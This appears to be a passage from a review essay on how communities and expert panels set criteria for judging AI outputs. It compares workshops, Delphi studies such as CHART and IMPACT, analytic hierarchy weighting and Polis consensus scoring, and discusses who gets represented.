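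Some of the detail from these workshops existed only in the facilitators' memories. An evaluator who has the rubric but not the facilitator misses many of the conditions attached to the criteria. Johnson and colleagues suggest clearer wording and a guide with borderline examples, which would help with both workshops and Delphi panels. A Delphi panel may preserve more of this detail because its members have to write down their reasons from the start.

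The best example of what the conversations added is the notetaker's keyboard. Real notetakers have either an ordinary QWERTY keyboard or a braille keyboard with a few large keys. Participants consistently preferred pictures with braille keyboards because they wanted to emphasise the tactile side of blind culture. The preference also fitted their shared goal of more public money for accessible technology. Nobody could learn this from a photograph of a notetaker, and an expert on the devices might not think of it, since both keyboards are accurate.

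Yet the final rubric allows either keyboard, so a picture with a QWERTY keyboard loses no marks, even though participants said in conversation that they preferred the other. The researchers left out features that participants treated as less essential, and they may have put this preference in that category.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its notetaker rubric allowed either kind of keyboard, as the participants' did, even though this is the point that best shows why one should ask blind people. But it also required "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person and which many notetakers don't have. Its rubric for the mridangam left out the black disc on each drumhead, which gives the drum its tone. Its rubric for the saree was much closer to the participants', although it allowed silk and they insisted on cotton. A newer model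 would probably know that notetakers don't need screens, but it would still have no authority to decide how blind people should appear in pictures.

The rubrics also leave out whatever participants couldn't agree on. The researchers dropped red tape on canes for this reason, but the omission favors people who accept the tape, because a rubric with no criterion about it lets taped canes pass. The disagreement can also affect how people apply other criteria. Two of the pictures prepared for the workshops had wide bands of red tape arranged like stripes, and the rubric forbids "decorative striped patterns". Someone who mistakes such a cane for a candy cane will fail it, even though someone who knows what the tape means will pass it. Johnson and colleagues warn that keeping only the criteria everyone shares risks repeating the dominant view within a community. They suggest bringing people back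 to discuss the disagreements, or using measures that allow more than one correct answer.

### Would a lighter method lose this?

Johnson and colleagues suggest Delphi as a lighter method but leave open how much of the commitment and depth of live sessions it could preserve. They had no asynchronous group for comparison and did not measure commitment. Their view that live contact matters deserves some weight because they sat through the conversations, but it isn't a finding about Delphi.

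All but one of the cane sessions had a single participant with sight loss, so little of their depth can have come from cane users prompting each other. Most of it must have come from the facilitator's follow-up questions and from the companions. Much of the rest of the sessions could easily move to a questionnaire. The pictures already had written descriptions, which a screen reader can read aloud, and participants gave simple verdicts of "can be shown" or "can never be shown". With more time, they could also have asked a companion to look at a picture twice.

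The follow-up questions are harder to replace. People might write "It looks like a walking stick" in a comment box, but the explanation that such pictures leave out blind people's own culture came only after someone asked for more. An organiser could send individual follow-up questions between rounds, but this takes almost as much work as an interview, and people may not answer. However, a Delphi panel would have let the cane users read each other's reasons, including what red tape means to those who use it. In the UK workshops, only one pair could do anything like this, and the researchers had to compare the sessions afterwards to find the disagreements. For the cane, the choice was mainly between a live conversation with an outsider and a slow written exchange with other cane users, and it isn't obvious which gives more depth.

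The case for live contact looks stronger in India, where every participant could respond to others from the community. But the paper doesn't distinguish what came from the group discussion from what people had already said when giving their own ratings.

The researchers describe their workshops as consultation, in the sense used in Arnstein's ladder. They warn that participants may see no improvement in the models they helped to judge, and advise organisers to be open about this.

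### Norms that people discover while talking

Researchers were showing people AI outputs and asking what was wrong with them before these workshops took place. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind discussed the outputs of language models with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. They wanted to know whose values AI systems should follow, while most researchers at the time were working on how to build values in. They concluded that discussing outputs is a good way to bring out "latent normative perspectives", views that people hold but have not put into words.

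If many preferences are latent, asking "What would make you reject a picture of a guide cane?" in an open first round will miss some of them, because people don't know the answer until they see a bad picture. This is mainly a reason to show examples, which a questionnaire can also do. A meeting is necessary only if people also need to hear others' reactions before they can work out their own.

### How conflicting advice became four criteria

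In India, the Samiksha project tried to gather detailed views from organisations and a larger number of responses from individuals. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes its first version, which tested how chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In the summer of 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health. They had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers but soon switched to loosely structured conversations that let each organisation talk about the work it knew best. The organisations had little time and received no payment.

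Their advice conflicted. One thought that a chatbot should be reassuring, even slightly optimistic, while directing the person to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers also heard that community health workers prefer short answers, whereas patients and carers like longer and more comforting ones. Out of all this they made four criteria for non-experts to apply:

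- clarity and fluency
- helpfulness and relevance
- accuracy, as far as a non-expert can tell
- completeness and conciseness

The last criterion combines both sides of the disagreement about length without settling it, so a rater who answers "somewhat" may mean that the answer was too short or too long. The test also left out other advice. The organisations had said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, but the test couldn't reward this because it consisted of single questions and answers. They had also asked for sensitivity to a person's family and social situation, which isn't among the four criteria. Someone could have written much the same list without consulting these organisations.

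The consultations had more influence on the questions. Fifteen paid data workers, all native speakers who use chatbots regularly, wrote 810 questions on topics the organisations had suggested. One person asked about a normal birth after a Caesarean, because everyone had started saying it was time for another child. Another asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue. Raters then chose the answer they preferred from each pair, without guidelines, and explained each choice in a voice message. Values missing from the four criteria could therefore still affect the results.

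*The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a page from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), one of the three organisations behind Samiksha, gives an example of what such broad criteria can miss. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him to go to jail, but asks what she can do to stay safe. The chatbot replies in English that she can complain to a Protection Officer or apply to a magistrate under a 2005 law. The answer is correct and names a next step, so it would pass many tests. An answer based on the experience of a helpline counsellor would offer her a confidential number she can call day or night, in her own language. One based on the advice of legal organisations would explain that a protection order is different from sending her husband to jail. A rater could call the chatbot's answer accurate, clear and even relevant,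 but might not see why it fails without knowing what women in her position are afraid of.

Hamna and colleagues also compared 23 human raters with two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, at about 0.13 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and more strongly with each other, at about 0.40. Both judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate well with anything. But the rankings also differed, with the human raters preferring Qwen3's answers and GPT-4o preferring Sarvam-M's. These correlations aren't comparable with the percentages for the cultural objects, but the pattern is similar. An LLM judge can check a concrete feature, such as white sections on a cane, fairly well, but its score on a criterion like "helpful" depends on its own interpretation of the word.

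Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas, and over 100,000 manual evaluations. Its organisers now take a sample of the ratings back to experts and civil-society partners to see whether they agree. CIP reports that, even at this size, the most valuable insights came from repeated conversations with partners about why an answer had failed and what would have worked better. This supports Johnson and colleagues' view, but it is again the impression of people who like working this way. The conversations were also with staff of organisations, who know a great deal about the people they serve but will not always use the chatbot themselves.

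### Sixteen patient and carer advocates, in two halves

*Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations* (Desai, 2026) reports a study that used discussion and repeated ranking to find out what matters when hospitals and clinics introduce AI tools for patients, such as a chatbot that asks follow-up questions about a cough and sends the doctor a summary. Sixteen advocates for patients and carers took part. In early 2024, seven of them discussed the topic in small groups, and the researchers turned their comments into a list of seven considerations. That November, the other nine rated and ranked the list online, discussed the results in small groups, and received a revised list to rank.

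For those nine, the process was close to a modified Delphi. They answered alone, saw how the group had answered, and ranked again after a meeting. The seven who supplied the ideas had no chance to rank them or see what the others changed.

The first ratings weren't much help in setting priorities, because nobody called any of the considerations unimportant or only slightly important. When people had to rank the considerations, they disagreed widely. The ranks for one consideration, that AI should support clinicians' work as a supplementary tool, ranged from 1 to 7 before the discussions and from 3 to 6 afterwards. The average ranks hardly changed. Clear standards for safety and transparency moved from third place on average to second, and involving patients stayed at second.

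The discussions did more to change the list. "Consult patients and provide choices" became a demand that patients and clinicians help design and test the tools before anyone introduces them. The advocates also asked for chatbots that can read answers aloud for people with dementia or people under stress in an emergency. When they explained their rankings, several said they thought all seven considerations were essential, and that dealing properly with the higher-ranked ones might also achieve the lower ones. Continuous monitoring, for instance, could follow from good standards. A developer who had seen only the averages might have cut monitoring from the list, even though some of the advocates expected to get it anyway.

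A Delphi questionnaire with a good comment box might also have picked this up. We can't tell from this study, because all nine people went through the discussion. The revised list was also worded differently, so the rankings changed partly because people were ranking different items. Desai notes that advocates may be more at ease with health information and technology than most patients. Most of the considerations are about how to introduce a tool, not what makes an answer good, so an evaluator would still have to turn them into criteria for outputs.

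### When some people take over and others don't come

Published accounts of workshops usually describe ones that went well. Two are unusually frank about problems, although neither describes a workshop on judging AI outputs.

In *Voice to Vision*, Hughes, Overney and colleagues (2025) worked with residents of a large American city on a website that shows how public comments influence plans for their neighbourhood. About 50 people applied and nine took part. On a city councillor's advice, the organisers reserved three places for community leaders, who were well known from public meetings and whose presence would help win local support. These leaders sometimes dominated the discussion in the day-long workshops, while younger participants had an advantage when working with digital tools.

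The organisers had invited influential people to get buy-in, which made participation less equal. A Delphi organiser could invite the same leaders and keep their comments anonymous. Hughes and colleagues kept reminding the group of its agreed rules and moved towards small groups of more similar people. This made participation more equal but reduced the exchange between generations, which they had found valuable. Participants also criticised the make-up of the group, since most were African-American women and none were men. This complaint seems less likely in an anonymous panel, whose members can't see who is missing.

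Workshops can also draw too few people. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes a workshop on fairness in AI hiring tools for young people who might face discrimination. Participants were to propose indicators of a fair system. One suggestion from the series of workshops was that candidates should be able to do the same interview in different formats. Ten people registered, but only one was there at the start, and three more arrived over the next forty minutes. Two of those three had not registered, so at least eight of the ten registrants never came.

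The workshop was unpaid and wasn't part of a larger event, unlike the better-attended sessions in the series. The organiser also couldn't send reminders because they had chosen not to collect names or email addresses, so that people worried about surveillance would feel able to sign up. A Delphi panel could not offer that protection so easily. Its members are anonymous to each other, but the organisers normally need a way to contact them for the next round and match their answers between rounds.

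Munarini found that the small group had advantages. The four people talked at length about their own experience, the facilitator could explain unfamiliar ideas to each of them, and one participant in the series later helped to run a session. Munarini argues that diversity matters more than attendance. That may be true for learning about a problem, but four people, however different, are very few to set criteria that others will have to live with. Three of the four Indian objects in the study by Johnson and colleagues also had groups of four, so one absence would have removed a quarter of the community's input. Someone who misses a workshop usually misses all of it, whereas a Delphi panellist can still answer a questionnaire a few days late.

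### From a video call to three months on Slack

Organisers can combine live and asynchronous sessions, as Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026) did in *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*. In April and May 2024, 27 freelancers met on Zoom in seven small groups. They criticised existing AI tools, imagined better ones and discussed how to achieve them. They also used an image generator to picture ideas they found hard to describe. From June to August, all 27 joined a workspace on Slack, a messaging platform, where they could read and comment when it suited them.

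A moderator posted a summary of the problems, ideas and plans from the calls, along with a folder of the pictures. The moderator kept track of who had proposed what, asked those people to explain or expand their ideas, and drew others in as an idea developed. Everyone could point out weaknesses in any group's proposals and suggest improvements. The summaries resembled the feedback in a Delphi study, but participants could reply to each other directly and didn't have to rate anything or reach a set level of agreement. The process also lacked Delphi's anonymity, so a freelancer who was reluctant to contradict someone on a call might have been just as reluctant on Slack.

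The order makes sense for a rubric. A facilitator could first ask cane users for the reasons behind their verdicts. The cane users could then spend a few weeks checking the organisers' wording of the criteria, and someone could object if the rubric allowed QWERTY keyboards when everybody had asked for braille ones. They could also discuss the red tape with each other, which the separate sessions in the UK gave them little chance to do. If the organisers wanted anonymity for this stage, they could replace the open chat with Delphi rounds.

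The freelancers' participation suggests that such a process is practicable for people like them, but not necessarily for others. The researchers had recruited them on Upwork, a website for remote work, and paid them $20 for the call and $10 for the months on Slack, plus bonuses for active participation. The freelancers were also designing tools for their own work, which gave them a reason to come back. Imteyaz and colleagues analysed the calls and the Slack discussions together, so their findings don't show how much the three months added to what people had already said on Zoom.

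## Delphi studies that set criteria for AI outputs

The closest attempts to use Delphi as Johnson and colleagues suggested come mostly from medicine, where several teams have used panels to decide how to judge chatbots and other AI systems. In the largest panel, 531 people rated items for the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) in two asynchronous rounds, and a smaller group then settled the text in live meetings (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*).

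### Rules for researchers, not for chatbots

CHART is a checklist of what researchers should disclose when they publish studies of how well chatbots summarise medical evidence or give health advice. Huo and colleagues found at least 137 such studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fewer than 40% included basic details such as when the researchers had questioned the chatbot, and most included too little information to identify the model.

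Researchers who follow the checklist name the model and its version, publish their prompts and the chatbot's answers, and explain who judged the answers and against what standard, which they choose themselves. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), a companion guide from the same collaboration, includes an invented example in which a surgical resident and a patient partner judge a chatbot's advice on appendicitis, counting an answer as correct only if it matches a surgical society's recommendation. A cold or confusing answer could pass that test, and the researchers would still have followed CHART as long as they described the test. An equivalent rule for pictures of canes would require evaluators to say who judged the pictures and how, without mentioning white sections.

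Readers who want to know what counts as a good answer therefore have to look at individual studies. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, a 2026 study that follows CHART, used a two-round modified Delphi to define a good answer. Panel members first scored candidate questions separately, then met to choose 25 and agree on when an answer counted as clinically useful and when it counted as safe. In the second round, after judging four models' answers, they reviewed the errors and wrote a better prompt together.

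These panellists saw real answers between rounds, which is unusual. The other panels described below rated only the names and definitions of criteria.

### What each stage of CHART contributed

Huo and colleagues drew 120 candidate items from their review of the 137 studies. They then invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors, ethicists and patient partners. Panellists marked each item "include", "maybe include", "uncertain", "maybe exclude" or "exclude". In the second round they could see the results and comments from the first. According to the companion guide, the voting ran from 6 May to 9 June 2024. About half of the people invited (531) took part in both rounds.

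Panellists also suggested 28 new items, which should have brought the total to 148, but Huo and colleagues report that the panel rated 140. They don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that people could still suggest items in the second round, and there was no third round to rate them in. If so, eight suggestions went to the smaller group unrated. The main text also doesn't include the 28 suggestions or the number that were kept, so readers can't tell from it how much of CHART came from the large panel.

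The organisers set a threshold of 80% in advance and pooled "include" with "maybe include". If 30% of the panel chose "include" and 50% chose "maybe include", the item would reach the threshold, although most of its supporters had doubts. An item with 78% for "include" and the rest "uncertain" would fall short. Pooling counts tentative support as much as firm support, which suits a first sorting of items but not a final decision.

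The first panel of 531 people only did an initial sorting. The organisers then took every item to a second panel of 48 people, together with the raw percentages. If at least 80% of the first panel had agreed either way on an item, the organisers asked the second panel whether to follow that view. They opened the other items for discussion. The second panel could reword items, add new ones and overrule the first panel.

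The panel held three four-hour meetings on Zoom, one more than planned. It widened CHART's scope from language models to all generative AI. Two subgroups, one on generative AI and one on statistics, revised the items in their areas. The panel reduced the 140 candidates to 12 items with 39 subitems. It may have merged many candidates rather than dropping them, and Huo and colleagues don't report how often it went against the large group.

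They write that no item needed a vote, because the panel discussed contentious ones until everyone agreed. But the companion guide reports that the panel approved every item it kept with at least 80% agreement and removed the others unanimously. Both accounts can be true if someone asked who agreed without holding a formal vote. Still, an 80% threshold allows up to nine of the 48 panelists to disagree, and readers can't find out whether anyone did, or on which items.

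The meetings also brought back the differences in status that anonymous rating removes. Senior academics and editors of leading journals shared the calls with four patient partners. (CHART appeared in several journals at once, and the BMJ Medicine version, *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), reports three patient partners.) Equal speaking time would have given each person 15 minutes in total. The result records only agreement, so it can't show whether the patient partners spoke freely.

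Finally, researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies tested the draft on published papers, in groups of five. After two rounds, they had asked for only minor changes to the wording, order and layout.

### Whose consensus CHART is

Huo and colleagues defined experts as people who had made important academic contributions, especially those who had already worked on reporting guidelines. They found the larger panel through the author lists of leading medical journals, calls in affiliated journals, and suggestions from the 48 members of the smaller panel. They do not state in the main text how many of the 531 were patients.

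CHART's panels were made up of people who write, review and edit studies. This is mostly reasonable for a reporting guideline, since they are the people it creates work for. Involving editors also makes journals more likely to enforce the guideline. In terms of legitimacy, CHART does well on effect but less well on who took part, because patients also have a stake in whether someone has tested their chatbot properly.

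Two of the subitems do concern patients. Researchers should describe any involvement of patients or the public in writing the prompts and in judging the answers, though a team that involved neither group can comply by saying so.

The four patient partners had little power over the outcome. If all four had opposed an item that the other 44 supported, agreement would still have been 92%. A group of 14 panel members now manages updates. Huo and colleagues list the members' backgrounds as medicine, epidemiology, data science, research methods and statistics, and don't mention patients. Any change needs 90% agreement, so two of the 14 can block it.

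CHART's "531 stakeholders" are not evidence of what patients want from a chatbot, because the group did not represent patients and was not asked that question. This does not make CHART a bad guideline.

### Two indexes for health chatbots

Two Chinese teams asked panels what makes a health chatbot good. Gu (2026), in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, wanted an index that reflects the patient's perspective. The team started with 26 indicators from the literature and four advisers, in five groups adapted from SERVQUAL, a standard framework for how customers experience a service. Twenty professionals then rated each indicator from 1 to 10. Ten worked in hospital quality control, seven at universities and three for health commissions.

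To stay on the list, an indicator needed a mean importance rating of at least 7, full marks from more than a fifth of the panel, and a standard deviation below a quarter of the mean. After the first round, Gu removed five indicators. Panellists met online and merged eight of the others into four, which left 17 for the second round.

The panel included no patients. Gu also left out diagnostic accuracy, on the grounds that patients generally lack the knowledge to judge it. This makes sense for a satisfaction survey, but people can want a correct diagnosis without being able to recognise one, and a patient on the panel might have pointed this out. The nearest indicator, "trustworthy advice", covers detailed explanations and consistency across repeated questions, so a chatbot that gave the same wrong diagnosis every time could score quite well on it.

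The other team's panel had 16 members, later 15, from fields such as health management, law, ethics and computing. Their index has 28 indicators, of which the accuracy of treatment recommendations carries the most weight.

Both teams used the **analytic hierarchy process** to decide how much weight each indicator should get. Experts compare two indicators at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale up to 9. Suppose an expert thinks clarity is twice as important as speed, and speed twice as important as kindness. To be consistent, the expert should rate clarity four times as important as kindness. The weights are then 4/7 for clarity, 2/7 for speed and 1/7 for kindness, which add up to 1. Real answers are rarely this consistent, and a program calculates how far they contradict each other. The second team let its software adjust contradictory answers automatically,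 so some of its weights may rest on comparisons that no expert made.

Experts first compare whole groups of indicators and then the indicators within each group, so

final weight = weight of the group × weight within the group.

The two indexes give very different weights to "emotional attention", which means noticing how users feel and making them feel cared for. Gu's panel gave it 0.063, about average for 17 indicators. The other panel gave its closest equivalent 0.011, less than a third of the average for 28. This is partly because the organisers grouped it differently. In Gu's index, it is one of three indicators about being human-like, which have a combined weight of 0.187. In the other, it is one of five aspects of user experience, which have a combined weight of only 0.111. The second team thinks its experts put safety and function first because these products are at an early stage.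 Neither panel is evidence of whether patients would agree.

### Ratings that settled very little

In the second team's study, an indicator was supposed to have a mean rating of at least 3.5 out of 5 and a standard deviation below a quarter of the mean to be kept. After the first round, every indicator and group heading had a high enough mean, but the ratings of six were too spread out. The team kept all six for the next round and deleted seven others that had met both conditions.

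Some of these deletions made sense because indicators overlapped, but others are harder to understand. The team deleted two indicators for poor feasibility, although the panel had rated the feasibility of each at 4.19 out of 5. It also deleted personalised treatment advice, which had scored 4.56 for importance and which patients might well have wanted to keep. The team had said in advance that it would consider comments and discussions as well as scores, but it made all the deletions itself, and none resulted from the consensus rule.

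The panel's agreement was also weaker than the researchers suggest. Kendall's W for importance fell from 0.20 in the first round to 0.13 in the second, far below the maximum of 1. They call this high agreement because it is statistically significant, but significance only means that the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. In Gu's study, W rose from 0.26 to 0.34, and Gu more cautiously calls the agreement moderate. Low values like these are expected when experts rate almost everything highly. The experts agree that all the criteria matter but not on which matter most, so the list of criteria is more trustworthy than the weights.

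*Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2025) examines what an LLM judge should look for in a story written partly or wholly by AI. Ten experts, made up of narrative designers and other game developers, rated 23 qualities from a literature review, such as coherence, surprise and character development, on a scale from 1 to 5. No quality had a median below 3. The experts also proposed adding a distinctive narrative voice and a proper relationship to the story's genre. These are first-round results, so the list is not final, and players have not yet been consulted. Valdivia and Burelli announced a second round and a large survey of players for a later paper.

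Their design has one feature that could help with rubrics. Besides rating importance, the experts sorted each quality with the Kano model, a scheme from product design that distinguishes, among others:

- must-haves, which people miss when they are absent but hardly notice when they are present
- performance qualities, where more is better
- delighters, which please people but which nobody misses

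The results differ from the importance ratings. The absence of toxic content came out as a must-have, but a developer who kept only the top-rated qualities would have dropped it, because its median rating was only 3 and no quality on the list had a lower one.

The same distinction between must-haves and delighters could have kept the preference for braille keyboards, which was lost in the workshop rubric for notetakers. A panel could have called readable braille a must-have and a braille keyboard a delighter. An evaluator could then fail pictures that lack readable braille and give extra credit to those that show a braille keyboard.

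### A stricter question for intensive care

Another way to avoid generous ratings is to ask panellists whether an item is necessary. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) did this in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, for AI systems that advise doctors in intensive care. Panellists commented in writing on a draft and then voted once, mostly during two online meetings. They saw the totals afterwards and could comment on the wording but did not vote again, so the study isn't a Delphi in the strict sense.

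The panel had 58 members from 12 countries and regions, and 42 of them voted, 25 from Taiwan. For each item they chose between "necessary", "useful but not necessary" and "not necessary". The researchers turned the answers into a **content validity ratio**,

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where n is the number of people who call an item necessary and N is the number of voters. It is 1 if everyone does, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Yeh and colleagues required at least 70%, or 30 of the 42 voters. They also required 80% to rate the item as relevant.

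Twenty-one of 24 subitems passed, including accuracy, honesty about uncertainty, and recognition of urgency. Of the three that failed, "next-step planning" got 29 votes, one too few, and "alternative options" got 27. The researchers counted a missing answer as "not necessary", so a single blank could have made "next-step planning" fail. The steering committee reviewed all three and removed them, partly because they overlapped with other subitems.

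The eight committee members also voted on the framework they were overseeing, so Yeh and colleagues repeated the calculation without their votes. The same three subitems failed on necessity, and two of the remaining 21 fell just below the threshold for relevance, at 79%.

The researchers deliberately excluded patients, carers and members of the public because the framework is for judging advice to clinicians. But patients and their families live with the consequences of that advice. "Patient-centred care", which covers patients' values and shared decisions, passed with some of the lowest support of any subitem. The researchers suggest that people interpret such terms differently across health systems. Former patients might have defined it more concretely, or might have argued harder for "alternative options".

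Yeh and colleagues have gone further than the other teams in testing whether people can apply the criteria. They wrote detailed scoring guides for each subitem, and eight clinicians used them to score AI-written reports on intensive-care patients. The clinicians agreed well with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect), and an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed closely with them (0.975). The detailed guides probably contributed to this agreement. But consistent scoring can't make up for a missing criterion, because every judge will leave it out.

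### What people wrote in 1,887 comments

*Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* (Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here on how much an asynchronous panel can say. The study developed Health CARE-AI, ten principles for how health professionals and their institutions should use AI, rather than criteria for AI outputs. Sixty-one people first discussed the subject at two professional meetings and in three focus groups. A two-round online Delphi followed.

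In the first round, unpaid participants rated 61 statements on a five-point scale and left 1,887 comments. The researchers considered 697 of these comments rich in content, or about 11 per statement. Although 58 of the 61 statements passed on their ratings, the researchers revised every statement because of the comments.

The first principle shows the difference this made. The version drafted after the focus groups called responsible AI a professional duty of the individual. In the first Delphi round, participants objected that individuals depend on their institutions' policies, and the revised version made it a duty shared by individuals, teams and institutions. A rating of 4 out of 5 alone would not have prompted that change. This suggests that questionnaires can bring out conditions and reasons, at least when the panellists are used to writing about their work.

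Much of this detail stayed in the researchers' file of comments, however, just as details from the cane workshops stayed in the facilitators' memories. The researchers did not formally analyse the comments, and they acknowledge that they can't describe in detail where participants disagreed. They also warn that apparent agreement may mean that people settled on the "least-objectionable wording". An evaluator who wants reasons from a Delphi panel has to plan time to analyse and publish them.

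The study also lost many participants. Of the 242 people who started the first questionnaire, 120 finished it. The researchers invited 103 people who had expressed interest in the second round, and 75 finished it, or 31% of those who had started the first. Sonnenberg and colleagues report a 96% completion rate for the second round, but this counts only people who had opened the questionnaire.

The dropouts affect how to read the final endorsement, in which 72 of the 75 remaining participants agreed that the framework clearly set out what professionals should do. People who found the project pointless or the principles wrong had several chances to leave before anyone asked them to endorse the framework. The 167 who left may also have been busy, since the researchers did not investigate their reasons.

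After the second round, the researchers used another 224 comments to polish the text. They removed the first principle's call for people to help refine policies as new concerns emerge. The changes may have improved the text, but the panel did not vote again, so it never rated the exact wording that now carries its endorsement.

### Who was on the panels and what they approved

The table compares the six studies. "Lay members" are people who took part as patients, carers or players.

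| Study | Panel | Lay members | Rounds | Rule for keeping an item | Completion | What happened to the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHART (Huo and colleagues) | 531, then 48 | Number unclear among the 531; 4 of 48 (8%) | 2, then 3 meetings | 80% "include" or "maybe include", then discussion | 51% of those invited did both rounds | 120 prepared and 28 suggested; 39 subitems at the end |
| Patient-perspective index (Gu) | 20 | None | 2, with a meeting in between | Mean of 7 out of 10, full marks from over 20%, limited spread | 100% | 26 prepared; 5 dropped, 8 merged into 4 |
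| Second chatbot index | 16, then 15 | None | 2 | Mean of 3.5 out of 5, limited spread | 15 of 16 (94%) | 34 prepared; 7 dropped, 1 added |
| IMPACT (Yeh and colleagues) | 58, of whom 42 voted | None | 1 vote | 70% "necessary" and 80% "relevant" | 72% of the panel voted | 24 prepared; 3 dropped |
| Game stories (Valdivia and Burelli) | 10 | None | 1 so far | None stated | Not reported | 23 prepared; none dropped, 2 suggested |
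| Health CARE-AI (Sonnenberg and colleagues) | 120, then 75 | 21%, then 25%, often with other roles | 2, after focus groups | 70% high and under 15% low ratings; then 70% "include" | 50% of starters in round 1; 73% of those invited in round 2 | 58 of 61 statements passed; all 10 principles kept |

The completion rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams counted from different starting points. Small panels of professionals whom the organisers had approached personally lost almost nobody. A community panel with open recruitment would probably have a completion rate closer to that of Health CARE-AI.

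These panels consist mainly of professionals. Health CARE-AI is the only one with a sizeable lay minority, though its figures are uncertain. The 21% is a share of about 238 people, nearly twice as many as finished the first questionnaire, so it is unclear how many patients and carers finished it. Participants could also tick several roles. To be eligible, they needed recent involvement with AI in health or education, which most patients don't have.

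In the second round of Health CARE-AI, a principle could pass even if every patient and carer partner voted to exclude it. They made up 19 of the 75 participants, so if everyone else had voted to include it, it would have had 75% support and passed. The first-round rule would have let them block it, because it required fewer than 15% of ratings to be low, but the organisers dropped this limit in the second round. Nothing suggests that patients actually opposed any principle.

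Professional panels can speak for a community if their members belong to it. Intensive-care doctors understand the advice they receive and have a stake in it, and IMPACT is a fair attempt to find out what they want from it. Gu's claim to a patient perspective is weaker because it rests on what hospital managers, academics and officials think patients value. They may be largely right, but confirming this requires asking patients, and Gu plans to test the index with users.

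Most prepared items passed the first rating. Excluding CHART, where merging makes it impossible to tell, 150 of 168 did (89%), though this figure is rough because the studies' rules differed. Preparation must explain some of this, since the teams drew on earlier research and several had already discussed their drafts with experts. But panellists also lose nothing by approving another sensible-sounding item, because in most of these studies they didn't have to give up one criterion to keep another until the list was nearly complete, if at all.

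A high pass rate therefore means that the panel found the list acceptable, not that it would have written the same one. If cane users approved nine out of ten criteria drafted by an engineer, the evaluator would know that they had no objection to those nine, but not whether the list contained what they cared about most. The panels' own suggestions are better evidence of that than their ratings. Valdivia and Burelli's experts noticed that a list of 23 qualities had no place for a writer's voice, and CHART's large panel thought of 28 things that a review of 137 studies had missed.

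Organisers could test how much a prepared list of criteria influences a panel by including a few that they believe nobody needs and seeing whether panellists reject them. Or they could give half of the panel the prepared list, ask the other half to write their own criteria from scratch, and then have everyone rate both sets together. If the highest-rated criteria came mainly from the half that started from scratch, the prepared list would have been a poor guide to what the community wanted, even if panellists had readily approved it.

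## Large-scale online voting on how AI should behave

On Polis, an online voting platform, participants write most of the list of statements themselves. Each person can submit short statements, such as "The cane should have white sections", and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Nobody can reply to a statement except by submitting another one. Organisers can involve very many people, who take part when it suits them and don't have to come back. But they leave out the second half of Delphi, in which participants see a summary of the reasons on each side and vote again.

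### How Polis scores agreement across groups

The software groups participants by their pattern of votes. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Organisers don't have to guess in advance which differences matter. But the software doesn't label the groups, and a group may mix people who differ in an important way, such as how much sight they have.

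To find statements that every group supports, Polis calculates a score called **group-aware consensus**. It estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with the statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

score = Π (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2), over every group g,

where A_g is the number of "agree" votes from group g and N_g is the total number of votes from that group, including passes. The added 1 and 2 pull estimates from small samples towards one half. If only one member of a group has voted, and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 and not 100%.

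Suppose the invented cane panel voted on Polis, and the software happened to find the same two groups, 20 people with some sight and 10 with none. The table shows the two earlier criteria and a new one, that the whole cane is visible.

| Criterion | Some sight | No sight | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cane stands out from the background | 18 of 20 agree | 3 of 10 agree | 70% | 0.29 |
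| The whole cane is visible | 15 of 20 agree | 7 of 10 agree | 73% | 0.48 |
| A written description comes with the picture | 5 of 20 agree | 8 of 10 agree | 43% | 0.20 |

The first score is 19/22 × 4/12, and the second is 16/22 × 8/12. The pooled percentages for the two criteria are almost the same, but the score is clearly higher for the one that both groups like.

The written description ranks last, although most people who can't see the picture want it. Two groups with 45% agreement each would also score about 0.20, so a low score can mean either that neither group cares much or that only one does. Like the 15% limit on low ratings, the score gives a minority some protection but doesn't help it get its own criteria accepted.

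Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. If 85% of every group agrees, the score is about 0.72 with two groups and 0.52 with four. Organisers therefore can't take a threshold from one vote and use it in another.

### A chatbot trained on principles from the public

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

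A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it by race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out people who might be affected by chatbots without following the news about them.

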